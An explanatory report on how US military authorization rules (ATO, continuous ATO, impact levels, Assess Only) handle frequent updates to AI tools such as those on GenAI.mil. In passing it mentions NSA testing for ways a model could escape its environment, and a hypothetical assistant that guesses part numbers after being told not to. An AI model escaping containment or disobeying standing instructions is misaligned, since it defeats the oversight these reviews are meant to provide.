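# Continuous deployment of AI tools in military networks and the security tradeoffs of frequent updates

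## How software is approved to run on military networks

In continuous deployment, developers release small changes often, through an automated pipeline that builds, tests, signs and ships each one. Commercial software companies adopted this practice long ago, and the companies that sell AI models now change their products every few weeks. Military networks follow an older approach. Before a system may run on one, specialists examine its security, and a named official then decides whether the armed forces can accept the remaining risk. That decision, the authorization to operate (ATO), is based on evidence about the system at the time of the examination. An AI tool that changes every few weeks soon differs from the version the specialists examined.

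The United States is the best documented case. Its Department of Defense (DoD) now also calls itself the Department of War (DoW), and the name on official papers depends on their date.

### Networks and impact levels

The department keeps information of different sensitivity on different networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic, much of it still sensitive, such as personnel files or shipping schedules. SIPRNet carries information classified up to secret, and top secret material travels on other separate networks. Raw intelligence that could reveal its source is usually also labeled Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which has its own handling rules.

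Much military software now runs on cloud servers. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which writes technical security standards for the department, grades the information on these servers by impact level (IL). DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four levels. IL2 is for unclassified information that needs no special control, such as the content of a public website. IL4 is for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but still needs protection. IL5 is for the same kind of information and for unclassified "national security systems". IL6 is for information classified up to secret. DISA places IL4 and IL5 on NIPRNet and IL6 on SIPRNet, and leaves missions above secret to other policies.

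Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, reported plans to put advanced AI from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and five other companies on IL6 and IL7 networks. DISA's January 2025 edition has no IL7; the term presumably refers to networks classified above secret.

Higher levels bring more requirements and expense, which makes the line between IL4 and IL5 contentious. Officials disagree about what counts as a national security system, and commanders tend to think their own systems are critical, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Most programs build even their development environments to IL5 as a precaution, because moving up a level midway is more disruptive than starting high. The chatbots ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government both hold IL5 accreditation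 and run on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The platform drew over 1.7 million users within nine months of launching, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*.

### The seven steps to an authorization

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information and systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian standards body, wrote the Risk Management Framework (RMF), the process agencies follow to meet that duty. DoD (2022) adopted it for every military system with digital capabilities, including weapons.

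DoW's *Department of War Announces New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* (2025) announced a five-phase successor to the RMF, which the trade outlet MeriTalk described as a replacement. However, DoW still listed the RMF instruction in its policy library in July 2026, and Carroll, writing a month later, treated the RMF as the framework in force.

The steps of the Risk Management Framework are prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. In a hypothetical case, a logistics command wants an AI assistant that answers questions about spare parts and drafts orders for them.

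During preparation, the organization decides who does what and how much risk it will tolerate. The authorizing official, the senior government official who will later make the authorization decision, also sets the authorization boundary, which defines the hardware, software and data that one authorization covers. For the spare-parts assistant, the boundary might include the chat application and the servers it runs on but exclude the stock database, which another office runs. Under DoD (2025), the department's guide to the cybersecurity of AI systems, the two sides would then need a written security agreement about the connection.

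Next, the program categorizes the system by how much damage would result if its information were leaked, altered, or unavailable. A leak from the assistant could show an adversary which aircraft lack parts. A corrupted answer could send the wrong part to a unit that has waited weeks for the right one. The authorizing official or a representative must approve the rating.

Programs choose security controls based on the system's rating. A control is a single security requirement, such as having administrators review the audit logs or having the system check its software for tampering. NIST's catalogue holds over 1,000 controls, and according to Carroll, several hundred apply to most military systems. Programs start from a standard baseline for their category and tailor it. They also write a plan for monitoring the controls once the system is running.

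To implement the security controls, engineers set up firewalls and encryption, and someone must write the rules on who gets an account and who removes it. For each control, the contractor uploads evidence to a repository, such as a scan result, a policy document, or sometimes only a written description.

An assessor then checks whether the controls are set up correctly, work as intended and have the desired effect. DoD wants assessors to automate these checks as far as they can and to consider reusing earlier results. Weaknesses the program cannot fix immediately go into a plan of action and milestones, which sets out how the program will deal with them.

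The authorizing official receives a package containing the security plan, the assessment report and the plan of action, and completes it with a written decision. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions, permit testing only, or reject it. A contractor may carry out the assessment, but only a government official can accept the risk. The official weighs the remaining weaknesses against the mission's need for the system. There is no formula for this, and two competent officials can reach different decisions on the same package.

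Throughout the system's life, the program tracks changes, assessors retest controls, and the authorizing official can revise the decision. According to Carroll, an authorization can run for up to three years but often runs for less. A program with only one year of funding may get a one-year authorization because it has no money to keep the system secure after that. A "significant" modification sends the program back through the RMF before the authorization expires. DoD refers program managers to an internal website for the meaning of "significant," but Carroll found that the term still lacks a precise definition, which matters a good deal for a product that changes every few weeks. Some systems instead hold a continuous authorization (cATO), which allows updates for as long as monitoring shows acceptable risk.

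### Borrowed controls and borrowed assessments

Meeting several hundred controls alone would overwhelm a small program, and few try. A program can instead put its application on a platform that the government has already authorized and inherit the platform's controls, including firewalls, logging, identity checks and data center locks. The Air Force's Platform One and the Navy's Black Pearl are examples, and companies such as Palantir operate others. Carroll estimates that such a platform can satisfy more than 80 percent of the controls required for an application designed to run on it. If 400 controls applied to the spare-parts assistant, its own team would be responsible for fewer than 80.

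Inheritance works in layers: DISA grants a cloud provider a provisional authorization, the platform inherits from the cloud, the application inherits from the platform, and an AI model inside the application can inherit from all three. This saves a lot of work, but the program then depends on evidence that other people maintain. Carroll describes how staff copy a cloud service's assessment report into their own package by hand, and how the copy then goes out of date as the service changes and is reassessed.

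Reciprocity saves work by letting one organization accept another's assessment instead of repeating it. A cloud service that has passed FedRAMP, the government-wide assessment program for cloud products, therefore counts as approved for IL2, while IL4 requires additional military controls. The authorization itself does not transfer from one user to the next. An ATO covers the people, procedures and mission as well as the software, so the Army needs its own decision for an assistant that the Air Force has already approved, even if it can reuse most of the evidence. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, each responsible for a field such as aircraft, finance or logistics. If the assistant handled SCI, the intelligence agencies would have to authorize it too.

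The deputy secretary of defense called for more sharing in DoD's *Resolving Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Reciprocity Issues* (2024). DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September 2026, requires software factories (the organizations and platforms that run pipelines) to produce standard machine-readable evidence, and requires authorizing officials to accept it rather than order a redundant assessment. Sharing matters for updates because a tool that runs under three authorizations falls under three officials, and a change to it may concern all of them.

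### The parts of an AI tool

DoD's AI guide divides an AI system into an infrastructure layer and a model. The infrastructure layer needs the ATO. The model is treated as a component and goes through a lighter procedure, Assess Only, whose results are added to the authorization package of the system that hosts it. This division works well enough for the paperwork but is too coarse for tracking updates, because the spare-parts assistant has at least six parts that can change separately.

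| Part | What it is in the spare-parts assistant | What typically changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting infrastructure | The servers, operating system and application code that run the model and log its use | The platform operator installs security patches |
| Model weights | The numbers, set in training, that turn a question into an answer | The vendor brings out a new version, or the program retrains the model |
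| Standing instructions | Text that the model receives before every question, such as an order never to guess a part number | An administrator rewrites it after complaints |
| Filters | Checks that block certain questions or answers | The vendor or the program adjusts them after misuse or false alarms |
| Retrieved data | Manuals and stock figures that the tool looks up and hands to the model | Clerks and other systems add to them daily |
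| Connected tools | Links through which the model can act, such as the order form | A unit asks for a new link, or for wider rights on an old one |

These parts change on different schedules, and no single office controls them all. The platform operator patches when a vulnerability appears, and the vendor releases a model when it is ready to sell. Ordinary users can also change parts of the system. ExecutiveGov lists files, projects and custom GPTs among the features of ChatGPT Mil. A custom GPT is a version of the chatbot that a user sets up with instructions and documents they choose, so a sergeant who makes one can change two of the six parts in an afternoon without a developer. Grok for Government offers reusable playbooks and configurable workspaces, which give users similar freedom.

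According to DoD's guide, AI systems may keep changing while in operation, through such things as updates to the training data, the addition of new models and changes of technical approach. These examples all concern the model or how developers build it, but changes to standing instructions or to the permissions of connected tools can alter what a user gets just as much.

### Updates to software, models, data and permissions

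A software update changes the code or configuration around a model, including patches to the host, new standing instructions, and most changes to filters. A model update changes the weights or replaces the model with another version or a different model. Some filters are themselves small models, so retraining one is also a model update. Changes to data or permissions leave the code and weights as they were. For example, the tool might start reading new documents, or gain the right to submit an order that it could previously only draft.

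Reviewers can inspect a software update directly by listing the lines that changed and running a scanner that compares each component with public catalogues of known vulnerabilities. The scanner requires an accurate inventory of those components, called a software bill of materials. A model update is harder to inspect. The new weights are a file of numbers, often billions of them, and comparing it with the old file does not reveal which questions will now get a different answer. Someone has to test the new model to find out. In addition to scan results, DoD therefore wants evidence of a model's source, training background and performance in security tests.

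Changes to data or permissions are the easiest to miss because every version number stays the same. Yet they can invalidate the categorization used to choose the system's controls. Stock figures for one depot may be harmless, but figures for every depot in a region might reveal how long the force there could fight. DoD recommends that owners review their AI systems' outputs, no later than when the authorization comes up for renewal, to check whether the system needs a different impact level. Three years between reviews would be a long time for a data source that changes daily. Permissions add a separate risk, because a wrong answer from a model that can place orders can cause a wrong delivery.

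DoW now requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, alongside the bill of materials. The list does not mention standing instructions, filters or permissions, and the requirement covers AI used to develop software, not AI that is itself the product.

An infrastructure patch can also call for retesting the model, even if it doesn't change the model's weights. If scans find serious weaknesses in the infrastructure, DoD expects administrators to fix them and the AI staff to then retest the model, in case the fix affected it.

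The program and its authorizing official therefore face a tradeoff. Waiting prolongs the exposure window, the time between the discovery of a flaw and the installation of its fix, when an attacker can use the flaw and operators go without a repair that already exists. Updating closes the window, but new code can bring new faults, and a new model can fail at something the old one did correctly, which engineers call a regression. An update also makes earlier test evidence out of date, because the tests were run on the previous version, which is also the version whose risk the official accepted. Carroll imagines a program manager who can either push the update on a generous reading of "significant" or hold it for months until the official's staff find time to review it. Whether updating too soon or waiting too long is worse depends on the case. A patch for a hole that attackers already exploit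 justifies some haste, whereas a replacement model that only writes better prose can wait for its tests.

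## How continuous deployment is meant to work under the rules

Continuous authorization is the Pentagon's main alternative to making program managers either call an update insignificant or wait months for a review. The department examines the pipeline that produces the releases, the team that runs it and the procedures the team follows, rather than each release. If all three are good enough, the team can release updates within an agreed boundary without seeking a new authorization each time.

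The approach depends on the pipeline's checks catching the faults that matter. An automated scanner is very good at detecting libraries with published vulnerabilities, probably better than an assessor who reviews the software once every three years. But it won't detect that a new version of the spare-parts assistant confuses two similar part numbers unless someone has written a test for that.

Someone who takes over a pipeline can insert malicious code into every application it serves, and each infected release will look properly approved. DoW's 2026 instruction on software therefore requires the services and agencies to treat pipelines as critical infrastructure and to authorize, monitor and protect them according to the missions at stake.

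### From Kessel Run to Instruction 8430.01

The Air Force adopted this approach early. It issued a memorandum on "ongoing authorization" for agile software on April 18, 2018, according to Rise8's *cATO Playbook* (2023). Teams develop agile software in short cycles and adjust it as users respond. Kessel Run, an Air Force software factory in Boston that built planning tools for air operations, became the best-known early example.

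Department-wide rules followed in February 2022 with the Department of Defense memo *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)*. In it, David McKeown, then the department's senior information security officer, wrote that programs focused on getting authorized under the RMF and fell short on monitoring risk afterward. Under the memo, an authorizing official who considers a system ready takes the case to the chief information security officer (CISO) of their own service or agency. The two then present their evidence to the department's CISO, who decides.

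A cATO has no expiry date, but the department can revoke it after poor monitoring results or an incident caused by careless security. The department can also revoke it because its own tolerance for risk has changed, so a system may lose its cATO without becoming less secure.

The memo also requires programs to follow an approved DevSecOps reference design. In DevSecOps, short for development, security and operations, one team writes the software, secures it and keeps it running. A reference design is the department's blueprint for the platform such a team uses. Federal News Network pointed out that a program could not qualify simply by saying it had adopted DevSecOps.

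*DevSecOps Continuous Authorization Implementation Guide* (Smiley, 2024) is the Department of Defense's guidance for software factories that want a cATO. The department's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* (2024) lists the evidence these factories must submit.

In September 2025 the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is intended to replace the RMF. DoW criticized the RMF for static checklists and manual processes that slowed delivery and still left systems vulnerable. The construct divides security work into design, build, test, onboard and operations phases. Teams turn on automated monitoring when a system enters service and rely on dashboards and alerts afterward. One of the construct's ten principles is a "constant ATO posture," which sounds much like extending the privilege in the 2022 memo to everyone. But the announcement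 contains no thresholds or deadlines, and the DoW policy library still lists the 2022 memo.

Congress focused on how long authorizing officials take. President Trump signed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 on December 18, 2025, according to Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Congressional Research Service (2026) summarized Section 1521 as calling for "mandatory timelines" for authorizing officials' work on cloud-hosted platforms, services and applications. A deadline should help a program whose package is waiting for review. But it doesn't give the official more staff, and an official who is short of time can meet it by reading less or refusing more. The section presumably doesn't cover software built into a ship or a missile.

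Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software*, took effect in September 2026 and is the broadest of these documents. It requires all software on DoW networks to have machine-readable evidence of its components, the integrity of its build and its security. Decisions should move down to the lowest practical level. The department still wants independent government teams to run periodic tests, because automation supplies only part of the evidence. Research software and early prototypes are exempt until they move into acquisition or operational use, and the services can ask for exceptions.

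According to DAU's *Software Acquisition*, the department's acquisition rules require at least one release a year after the first, with security fixes outside the normal schedule where necessary. That minimum is low for a product whose vendor may release several new models in the same year.

### What a program must demonstrate

The 2022 memo names three competencies: continuous monitoring, active cyber defense and a secure software supply chain.

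Continuous monitoring means the program keeps checking all its controls after the authorization. A machine can check every few minutes whether a server still encrypts its disks, but a person has to check whether data center guards follow their procedures. The Department of Defense criteria allow intervals that range from seconds for automated controls to a year for manual ones. Results go to a dashboard that the authorizing official can consult at any time, and an alert goes off when a result crosses a threshold the program agreed on in advance.

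The Department of Defense memo puts all security controls on the dashboard, while under the later criteria, a program demonstrates which controls feed it. This may just be a realistic concession, since many manual controls produce nothing that a dashboard could display in real time. But the small difference could matter, because an official who sees no problems on the dashboard also needs to know how many controls it leaves out.

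Active cyber defense is the ability to detect and counter an attacker in real or near real time. McKeown's memo explicitly states that scanning and patching are not enough. The program also needs a certified cybersecurity service provider, an organization that watches military networks and responds to attacks. Edwards (2026), in *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements*, reported that these providers must triage an incident within 72 hours and notify U.S. Cyber Command within 24. These are maximum times, but they are much longer than real or near real time.

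A secure software supply chain means knowing where every component came from and preventing anyone from tampering with it on the way. The program supplies a bill of materials for the platform and an automatically exported one for each product that passes through it. The program also has to explain how it checks these lists when a new vulnerability becomes public.

Evaluators then look for all three competencies in the platform, the processes and the people. Under the Department of Defense criteria, team members need training for their roles, and no one should have more access rights than the job requires. The whole team practices responding to incidents in tabletop exercises, including what to do when a control gate closes. A working group under senior leadership watches for insiders who might abuse their access, which makes sense when a single developer's change can reach production within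 hours.

The system must already have a current ATO with no "High" or "Very High" findings, so a new product has to go through the ordinary process first. A qualified outside party must also carry out a penetration test, trying to break into both the development and operational environments as an attacker would. The test must take place within 90 days and then every year, although the criteria are unclear about when the 90 days begin.

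These conditions keep out some of the systems that most need fast updates. A program with a "High" finding can't get a cATO, so it has to fix the finding through the slower process. Kroger (2026) similarly complains in *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage* that new programs must meet the standards of teams that have been improving for years. Kroger argues that it is absurd to block a new build on security grounds when it would cut the vulnerabilities in a system already in use from 100 to 90.

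Kroger works for Rise8, which publishes the cATO playbook, and so has an interest in wider adoption. The arithmetic is also a bit too simple, because one new vulnerability that an attacker can reach from outside may be worse than ten old ones that nobody can reach. Still, the objection seems right about individual patches, because a new build should be compared with the old one that would otherwise keep running, not with an ideal system. But the department has good reason to be strict about which teams may release without prior review, because the team's own checks are then most of the remaining protection.

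### One patch, from code change to possible revocation

Suppose the spare-parts assistant runs on a platform with a cATO, and researchers announce a flaw in the library it uses to read PDF manuals. An attacker who plants a rigged manual could run commands on the server. The team can quickly find every application that contains the faulty library by searching the platform's archive of bills of materials.

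A developer replaces the library with a corrected version, and a colleague reviews the change. The developer is responsible for the change even if an AI tool wrote part of it. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the 2026 instruction classifies AI-generated code as "unverified input." A person must approve any AI-written change to functions critical to security or safety.

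Next, the pipeline builds the program from its source code and records where each piece came from and how the build ran. This record, called provenance, lets others check that the running program came from the reviewed code and not from a copy on somebody's laptop.

The pipeline then runs several scans. Static analysis examines the code without running it, while dynamic analysis tests the program as it runs. Another tool checks the open-source components for published flaws. The pipeline also scans the files that define how the servers are set up. Many platforms keep the entire configuration in these files so that administrators can rebuild a server from scratch and know how it is configured. After the scans, the pipeline exports a new bill of materials, which should show the corrected library.

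At a control gate, the pipeline compares the results with preset limits. The team might configure the gate to stop any release with a high-severity finding and let minor findings through with an entry in the plan of action. If the corrected library brings in another component with a serious flaw, the gate closes and the patch goes back to the developer. The Department of Defense criteria require a description of each gate and of what opens and closes it, but they set no common limits. Programs derive their own from their service's risk guidance, so a patch that passes at one software factory might fail at another.

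If a release passes the gate, the pipeline signs it. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a cryptographic signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The 2026 instruction requires DoW components to have a cryptographically verifiable chain of custody for their software, and signing is the usual way to provide one. A valid signature proves that nobody altered the file after the pipeline approved it, but not that the file is safe.

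The team tests the signed release in a staging environment, a copy of the live system. For this patch, testers would probably check that the assistant still correctly reads the tables in a few hundred old manuals. The team then deploys the release to the live system without applying for a new authorization, and the authorizing official can follow the change on the dashboard.

If an update breaks something, the team can roll it back. The instruction lists rollback and recovery mechanisms among the things that make software resilient. Rollback is an excellent safeguard for a new feature, but it is awkward for a security patch because returning to the previous version also restores the vulnerability. The team would have to keep a patched assistant that misreads manuals, return to one that an attacker can take over, or switch the assistant off until a better patch is ready.

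Suppose that two days after the release, monitoring shows the assistant's server contacting an unknown address. The platform can automatically shut down the affected container, the sealed package in which the application runs. An alert goes to the security staff, and the cybersecurity service provider investigates with the security control assessor. If the problem stays within the agreed thresholds, they fix it and releases continue. Otherwise, either of them can open a review of the cATO, after which the CISO may revoke it.

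Revoking a system's cATO doesn't shut it down. Under the Department of Defense memo, the system can keep its existing ATO, and the later criteria allow it to revert to the original ATO if the official who previously authorized it approves. The team can then no longer release updates without fresh review.

This fallback has a weakness, because the original decision may rest on tests of a version that is dozens of releases old. Programs have to update their authorization documents as monitoring turns up changes, which should narrow the gap, but the official still has to decide whether the current version is acceptable. If the official refuses, the rules provide no obvious next step. They also don't specify what should happen to urgent patches that are halfway through the pipeline at the time of the revocation. Blocking them would leave users without urgent fixes because of the program's poor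 security, but releasing them would mean relying on a process the CISO has just stopped trusting.

A cATO also does not guarantee that vulnerabilities are dealt with quickly. Under the criteria, a program records critical and moderate vulnerabilities when it discovers them and deals with them within a time "acceptable to the AO." Continuous authorization removes the wait for permission, but one official still decides how long a flaw may stay open.

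### Ships, weapons and disconnected networks

The patch was easy to deploy because the software factory and the assistant shared one authorization boundary. The Department of Defense calls this arrangement the main use of a cATO. Its example is software that teams build and run on Party Bus, a service of the Air Force's Platform One.

Continuous deployment is harder when software has to run outside the factory that built it. The Forge, a Navy software factory, builds software for ships, and each ship has its own ATO. A cATO for the factory speeds up the work only until the release is ready to go aboard, because the ship is a separate authorization boundary with its own authorizing official. The factory and the ship need agreements that let software move to the ship and test results and user feedback come back.

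Ideally, the ship's official accepts the factory's evidence through reciprocity, as the 2026 instruction requires. That evidence should be enough for many patches, but the factory can only test conditions it can reproduce. If the spare-parts assistant ran aboard a ship, it might depend on an older database or share a server with other programs, and a patch that worked ashore could fail there. The crew would also have to find time to install the patch, preferably when no operation was under way.

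Monitoring also gets harder, because a ship may have little bandwidth at sea or may stop transmitting to avoid detection. A dashboard on shore would then show the ship's last report, which could be several days old, and outside specialists might not see an alert raised aboard until the ship reconnected. DoW wants its shared software tools to work across classification levels and in disconnected environments, but Instruction 8430.01 contains no procedure for continuously monitoring a system that is offline for weeks.

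Classified networks pose a similar problem on land. Contractors often write and test code in an unclassified environment before moving it to the classified one, and Carroll notes that this development environment needs its own ATO. A tool on SIPRNet may therefore need two authorizations. Feedback is also harder to get, because the logs needed to diagnose a failure may be classified, and the engineer who could fix the failure may not be cleared to read them.

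The vendor usually trains an AI model in its own data centers, outside any military software factory. The pipeline can check that the model file arrived intact, but it did not monitor the training as it monitors the build of ordinary code, and none of the cATO criteria covers model weights.

### How many systems have a cATO

As far as the public record shows, the department has awarded very few continuous authorizations to operate. In October 2024, more than two and a half years after the memo, McKeown told a conference that it had not yet awarded any, MeriTalk reported. Three candidates, all DevSecOps environments, were under review.

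By April 2026 the Army had four approved platforms, one at a command and three in program offices, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). SIGNAL Media named two Army systems under the framework: Nett Warrior, a device that shows soldiers maps and their comrades' positions, and Gabriel Nimbus, which supports cyber defense.

The U.S. Army's *Army Development, Security, and Operations Pipeline Certification* (2024) sets up the Army's own procedure for certifying pipelines. A companion memo, *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024), provides the criteria for moving from an ordinary ATO to a continuous one. All Army software development that supports systems that need an ATO is supposed to move to certified platforms.

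The Air Force also uses the term cATO. VIA Science's *VIA Agentic Solution Awarded IL5 Continuous Authority to Operate* (2026) announced that the service had granted a cATO at IL5 to eJARVIS, a tool that uses language models to analyze data and write code. The company says it has switched language models nine times since it began working with the Air Force, while keeping its cATO. That would be a remarkable record, because replacing a model is a far bigger change than patching a library. But the claim comes from a press release that does not describe what anyone tested before each switch.

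Any total of cATOs depends on whether it includes approvals by individual services. The 2022 memo reserves approval for the department's CISO, but the Air Force was granting its own authorizations of this kind years before McKeown reported a total of zero. A service's approval may be sound without meeting the department's criteria, and two systems with a "cATO" may have gone through quite different examinations.

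Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer, gave the best public figures on speed to Federal News Network. He said that one pipeline, which includes hardware, had gone from two simultaneous development efforts to 23. Its latest delivery took about a week instead of the usual 30 to 45 days. Another platform ships code for cyber defense every day with little human review. The new process replaces an 80-page document that officials used to compile for each system.

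A fourfold to sixfold gain in speed would matter a lot to a unit waiting for a fix. But Garciga was describing the Army's most successful pipeline, and was in charge of the effort. The figures also cover only delivery, not how many releases failed or needed a rollback, or how many vulnerabilities got through, so they can't show whether the Army maintained security as it sped up.

Money may be one reason the numbers are small. The Department of Defense acknowledged in its report on the state of DevSecOps that software factories struggle with inconsistent funding and with business models that limit their growth. A program can bring in consultants for a short time to prepare for a conventional assessment, but continuous monitoring needs people every week for as long as the system runs.

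### Project Gatekeeper and the British alternative

The Army's Project Gatekeeper covers an earlier stage, when a company has a product but no authorization. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, described the plan in September 2026. Companies would connect to Army pipelines, which would scan their code, check it against security rules and produce evidence for an ATO package, MeriTalk reported. The companies would log in through Login.gov, the government's public sign-in service, and supply their own access to commercial AI models that analyze the code.

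The version that went live on October 23 was more limited. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that only vendors with a Defense Department access card could log in at first. Login.gov access and the AI models were still to come, and the Army had not named the models. Vendors test their code in containers isolated from operational data. They can do this before bidding for a contract, so they learn early what they need to fix.

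Chiulli hopes that a company will be able to submit code and get a "green check mark" within minutes. The mark is not an authorization, because according to MeriTalk the authorizing official still decides whether to accept the risk. The company also still has to find a military user who wants the product. Gatekeeper helps produce evidence for that decision faster, while a cATO changes what happens after approval. If the official's review is the main source of delay, faster evidence will mostly increase the number of products waiting for review.

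With quick feedback, a vendor that can resubmit code every few minutes will also soon learn what the scanners detect. For honest companies this is the purpose of the feedback, and it should lead to better code. But when a product has gone through the same scanner 50 times, a clean result is weaker evidence that it has no flaws the scanner can't detect, so the independent tests in the 2026 instruction become more important.

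In 2023, Britain's Ministry of Defence began replacing accreditation, in which a specialist accreditor signed off a system's security, with an approach called Secure by Design. The leaders of each program are now responsible for managing its cyber risk from the first design until the system leaves service. Under Secure by Design, there is no accreditor's certificate for an update to invalidate.

Even with a cATO, the American system keeps an authorizing official who does not answer for the program's schedule or budget. Carroll describes this separation as deliberate, because it stops cost and schedule pressure from overriding security. But the official can also delay a useful fix without bearing the consequences. Under the British system, Secure by Design, a program's leaders bear the consequences of delay directly, so they may be tempted to call a risk acceptable when a deadline is close.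 Secure by Design probably suits frequent updates better, provided someone outside the program still checks the work.

### Rules and practice

All these documents describe what officials intend. It is hard to establish whether the reforms have shortened approvals, because hardly anyone seems to have measured approval times. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline figures and found none for the whole process or its individual stages. Existing estimates use different start and end points, so comparing the years before and after the 2022 memo would mean little. Carroll still concludes from documents and practitioners' accounts that the ATO remained a major obstacle in 2026, after more than a decade of reform. One former intelligence officer recalled critical fixes "sitting on the shelf" while they waited for approval.

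A cATO is limited evidence of how a pipeline behaves in daily use, because a program may prove that a control gate works by demonstrating it in a non-production environment or submitting screenshots of its output. Neither would show how often the team overrides the gate when a commander is waiting for the release.

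## How the rules treat a new version of an AI model

The Department of War (2026) wants the latest commercial AI models to reach its users within 30 days of public release. Secretary Pete Hegseth set this target in an AI strategy memo dated January 9, 2026, and made it a primary criterion for future model purchases. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which coordinates the department's use of AI, must work out delivery schedules with vendors to make the target achievable.

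Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, that the department cannot work with models that are months or years old, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The memo does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a model does what its developers and users intend. A version of the spare-parts assistant that guessed part numbers after being told never to would be imperfectly aligned. The memo applies Hegseth's comparison both to chatbots that draft travel forms, where it may well hold, and to models that support decisions about targets, where it is much less obvious.

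The memo counts ATOs, testing and certification among the "blockers" that slow the department down. It sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement. The board cannot waive FISMA, but it can presumably waive many of the procedures for approving a model, because they are the department's own. The CDAO must also report every month on how fast the department's flagship AI projects deploy. The memo calls for figures on speed, usage and mission impact, but not on failed updates.

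### GenAI.mil and the 30-day target

GenAI.mil is the best public test of the target. It opened on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government as its only product. Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform* (2025) described it as apparently one of the first mass deployments of a commercial generative AI tool across the Pentagon. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, promised at the launch to put AI on the desktops of 3 million people by the end of the week.

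Use grew more slowly than that, but still very fast. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business, counted 500,000 users after a week and a million after a month. When the second Trump administration began, only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, according to James Mazol, a senior research official. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that about 500,000 of the platform's 1.7 million users seemed to use generative AI almost every day. A faulty model update on GenAI.mil could therefore disrupt the work of about half a million people at once.

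The clearest evidence on the 30-day target concerns Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports that commercial customers got the model in February 2026 and GenAI.mil users got the full release eight weeks later, in April. That is almost twice the target, but military users had already worked with a preview for several weeks. The memo does not specify whether a preview counts as deployment. If it does, Google may have met the target or come close. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) notes that a smaller model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, arrived at about the same time.

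Dahut presented the eight weeks as an achievement. Google uses software to separate its government customers from its other customers, while some competitors give government customers physically separate data centers. Dahut said Google's approach lets it get products accredited faster. Google has an interest in making that claim, but the fact that its competitors arrived more slowly is consistent with it.

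OpenAI and the Pentagon began work on a military ChatGPT in February 2026. In June, an OpenAI official expected it to go live in early July. It went live on August 31, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). DISA builds the environment where the model will run, while the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could get out. A former defense official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous." Grok for Government went live the same day as ChatGPT, more than eight months after the Pentagon signed an agreement to bring xAI's model to the platform.

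*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil launched with GPT-5.4 Terra, although OpenAI had a newer version, GPT-5.6 Terra. A person familiar with the company's work said the newer version would follow soon. Version numbers do not measure the delay in days, so this alone does not prove that OpenAI missed the target, but it shows how a vendor can move to a newer version while the government is still examining the previous one.

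A new vendor also needs a new environment, but a new version from an existing vendor can reuse the old one. The months that ChatGPT and Grok took are therefore a poor guide to how long an ordinary model update takes. Gemini 3.1 Pro provides the only fairly clean measurement, and it missed the 30-day deadline unless previews count.

All three product families run on GenAI.mil at IL5. Mazol told Harper's conference audience that the department would also bring frontier models, the most capable on the market, to SIPRNet, to the top secret network JWICS and to special access programs, which restrict information even further. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, relayed a report that the platform already hosted several companies' tools at IL6 and IL7. But the same article quotes Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, as saying the department was still looking at higher classification levels.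 The 30 days will be harder to meet there because vendors have to move each release onto a network that many of their engineers may not use.

### What Assess Only requires

Stanley says an authorization to operate (ATO) can take two years, which would make a 30-day target impossible to meet. The AI cybersecurity guide that DoD published in July 2025, six months before Hegseth's memo, offers a shorter route in which a model goes through the Assess Only process and needs no ATO of its own.

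The program first identifies the cybersecurity requirements that apply to the model and tailors the controls. It then tests the model against them. A security control assessor reviews the results before they go to the authorizing official with the rest of the host system's package. DoD describes the necessary evidence in several places in the guide, and together they call for:

- the model's source and the documents from its purchase
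- its training background
- a software bill of materials, where one applies
- results of vulnerability and secure code scans, which the team should run whenever it adds a new model
- checks that nobody has tampered with the model or its software
- results of cybersecurity tests and of tests of the model's performance
- records of how the team manages changes

A program that trains its own model can produce all of this, but one that buys a commercial model depends on the vendor for the training background and may have to accept a summary.

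DoD acknowledges that it has no general standard for how much evidence is enough. The development team has to ask its authorizing official what must be verified at each control gate before the model can move on, so two officials may require different tests of the same model.

The guide also states that authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance," although performance figures should inform their decisions. This is reasonable, because a security official is rarely an expert on aircraft parts. But if a new version read tables slightly worse than the old one and opened no security hole, the official could approve it without breaking the rules. No one would notice the decline unless the logistics command tested for it.

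DoD's starting point is that adding a model to an approved system will "typically" not require a new authorization. The system "should" need one if its risk posture (the overall level of risk it carries) changes. The authorizing official makes the final decision.

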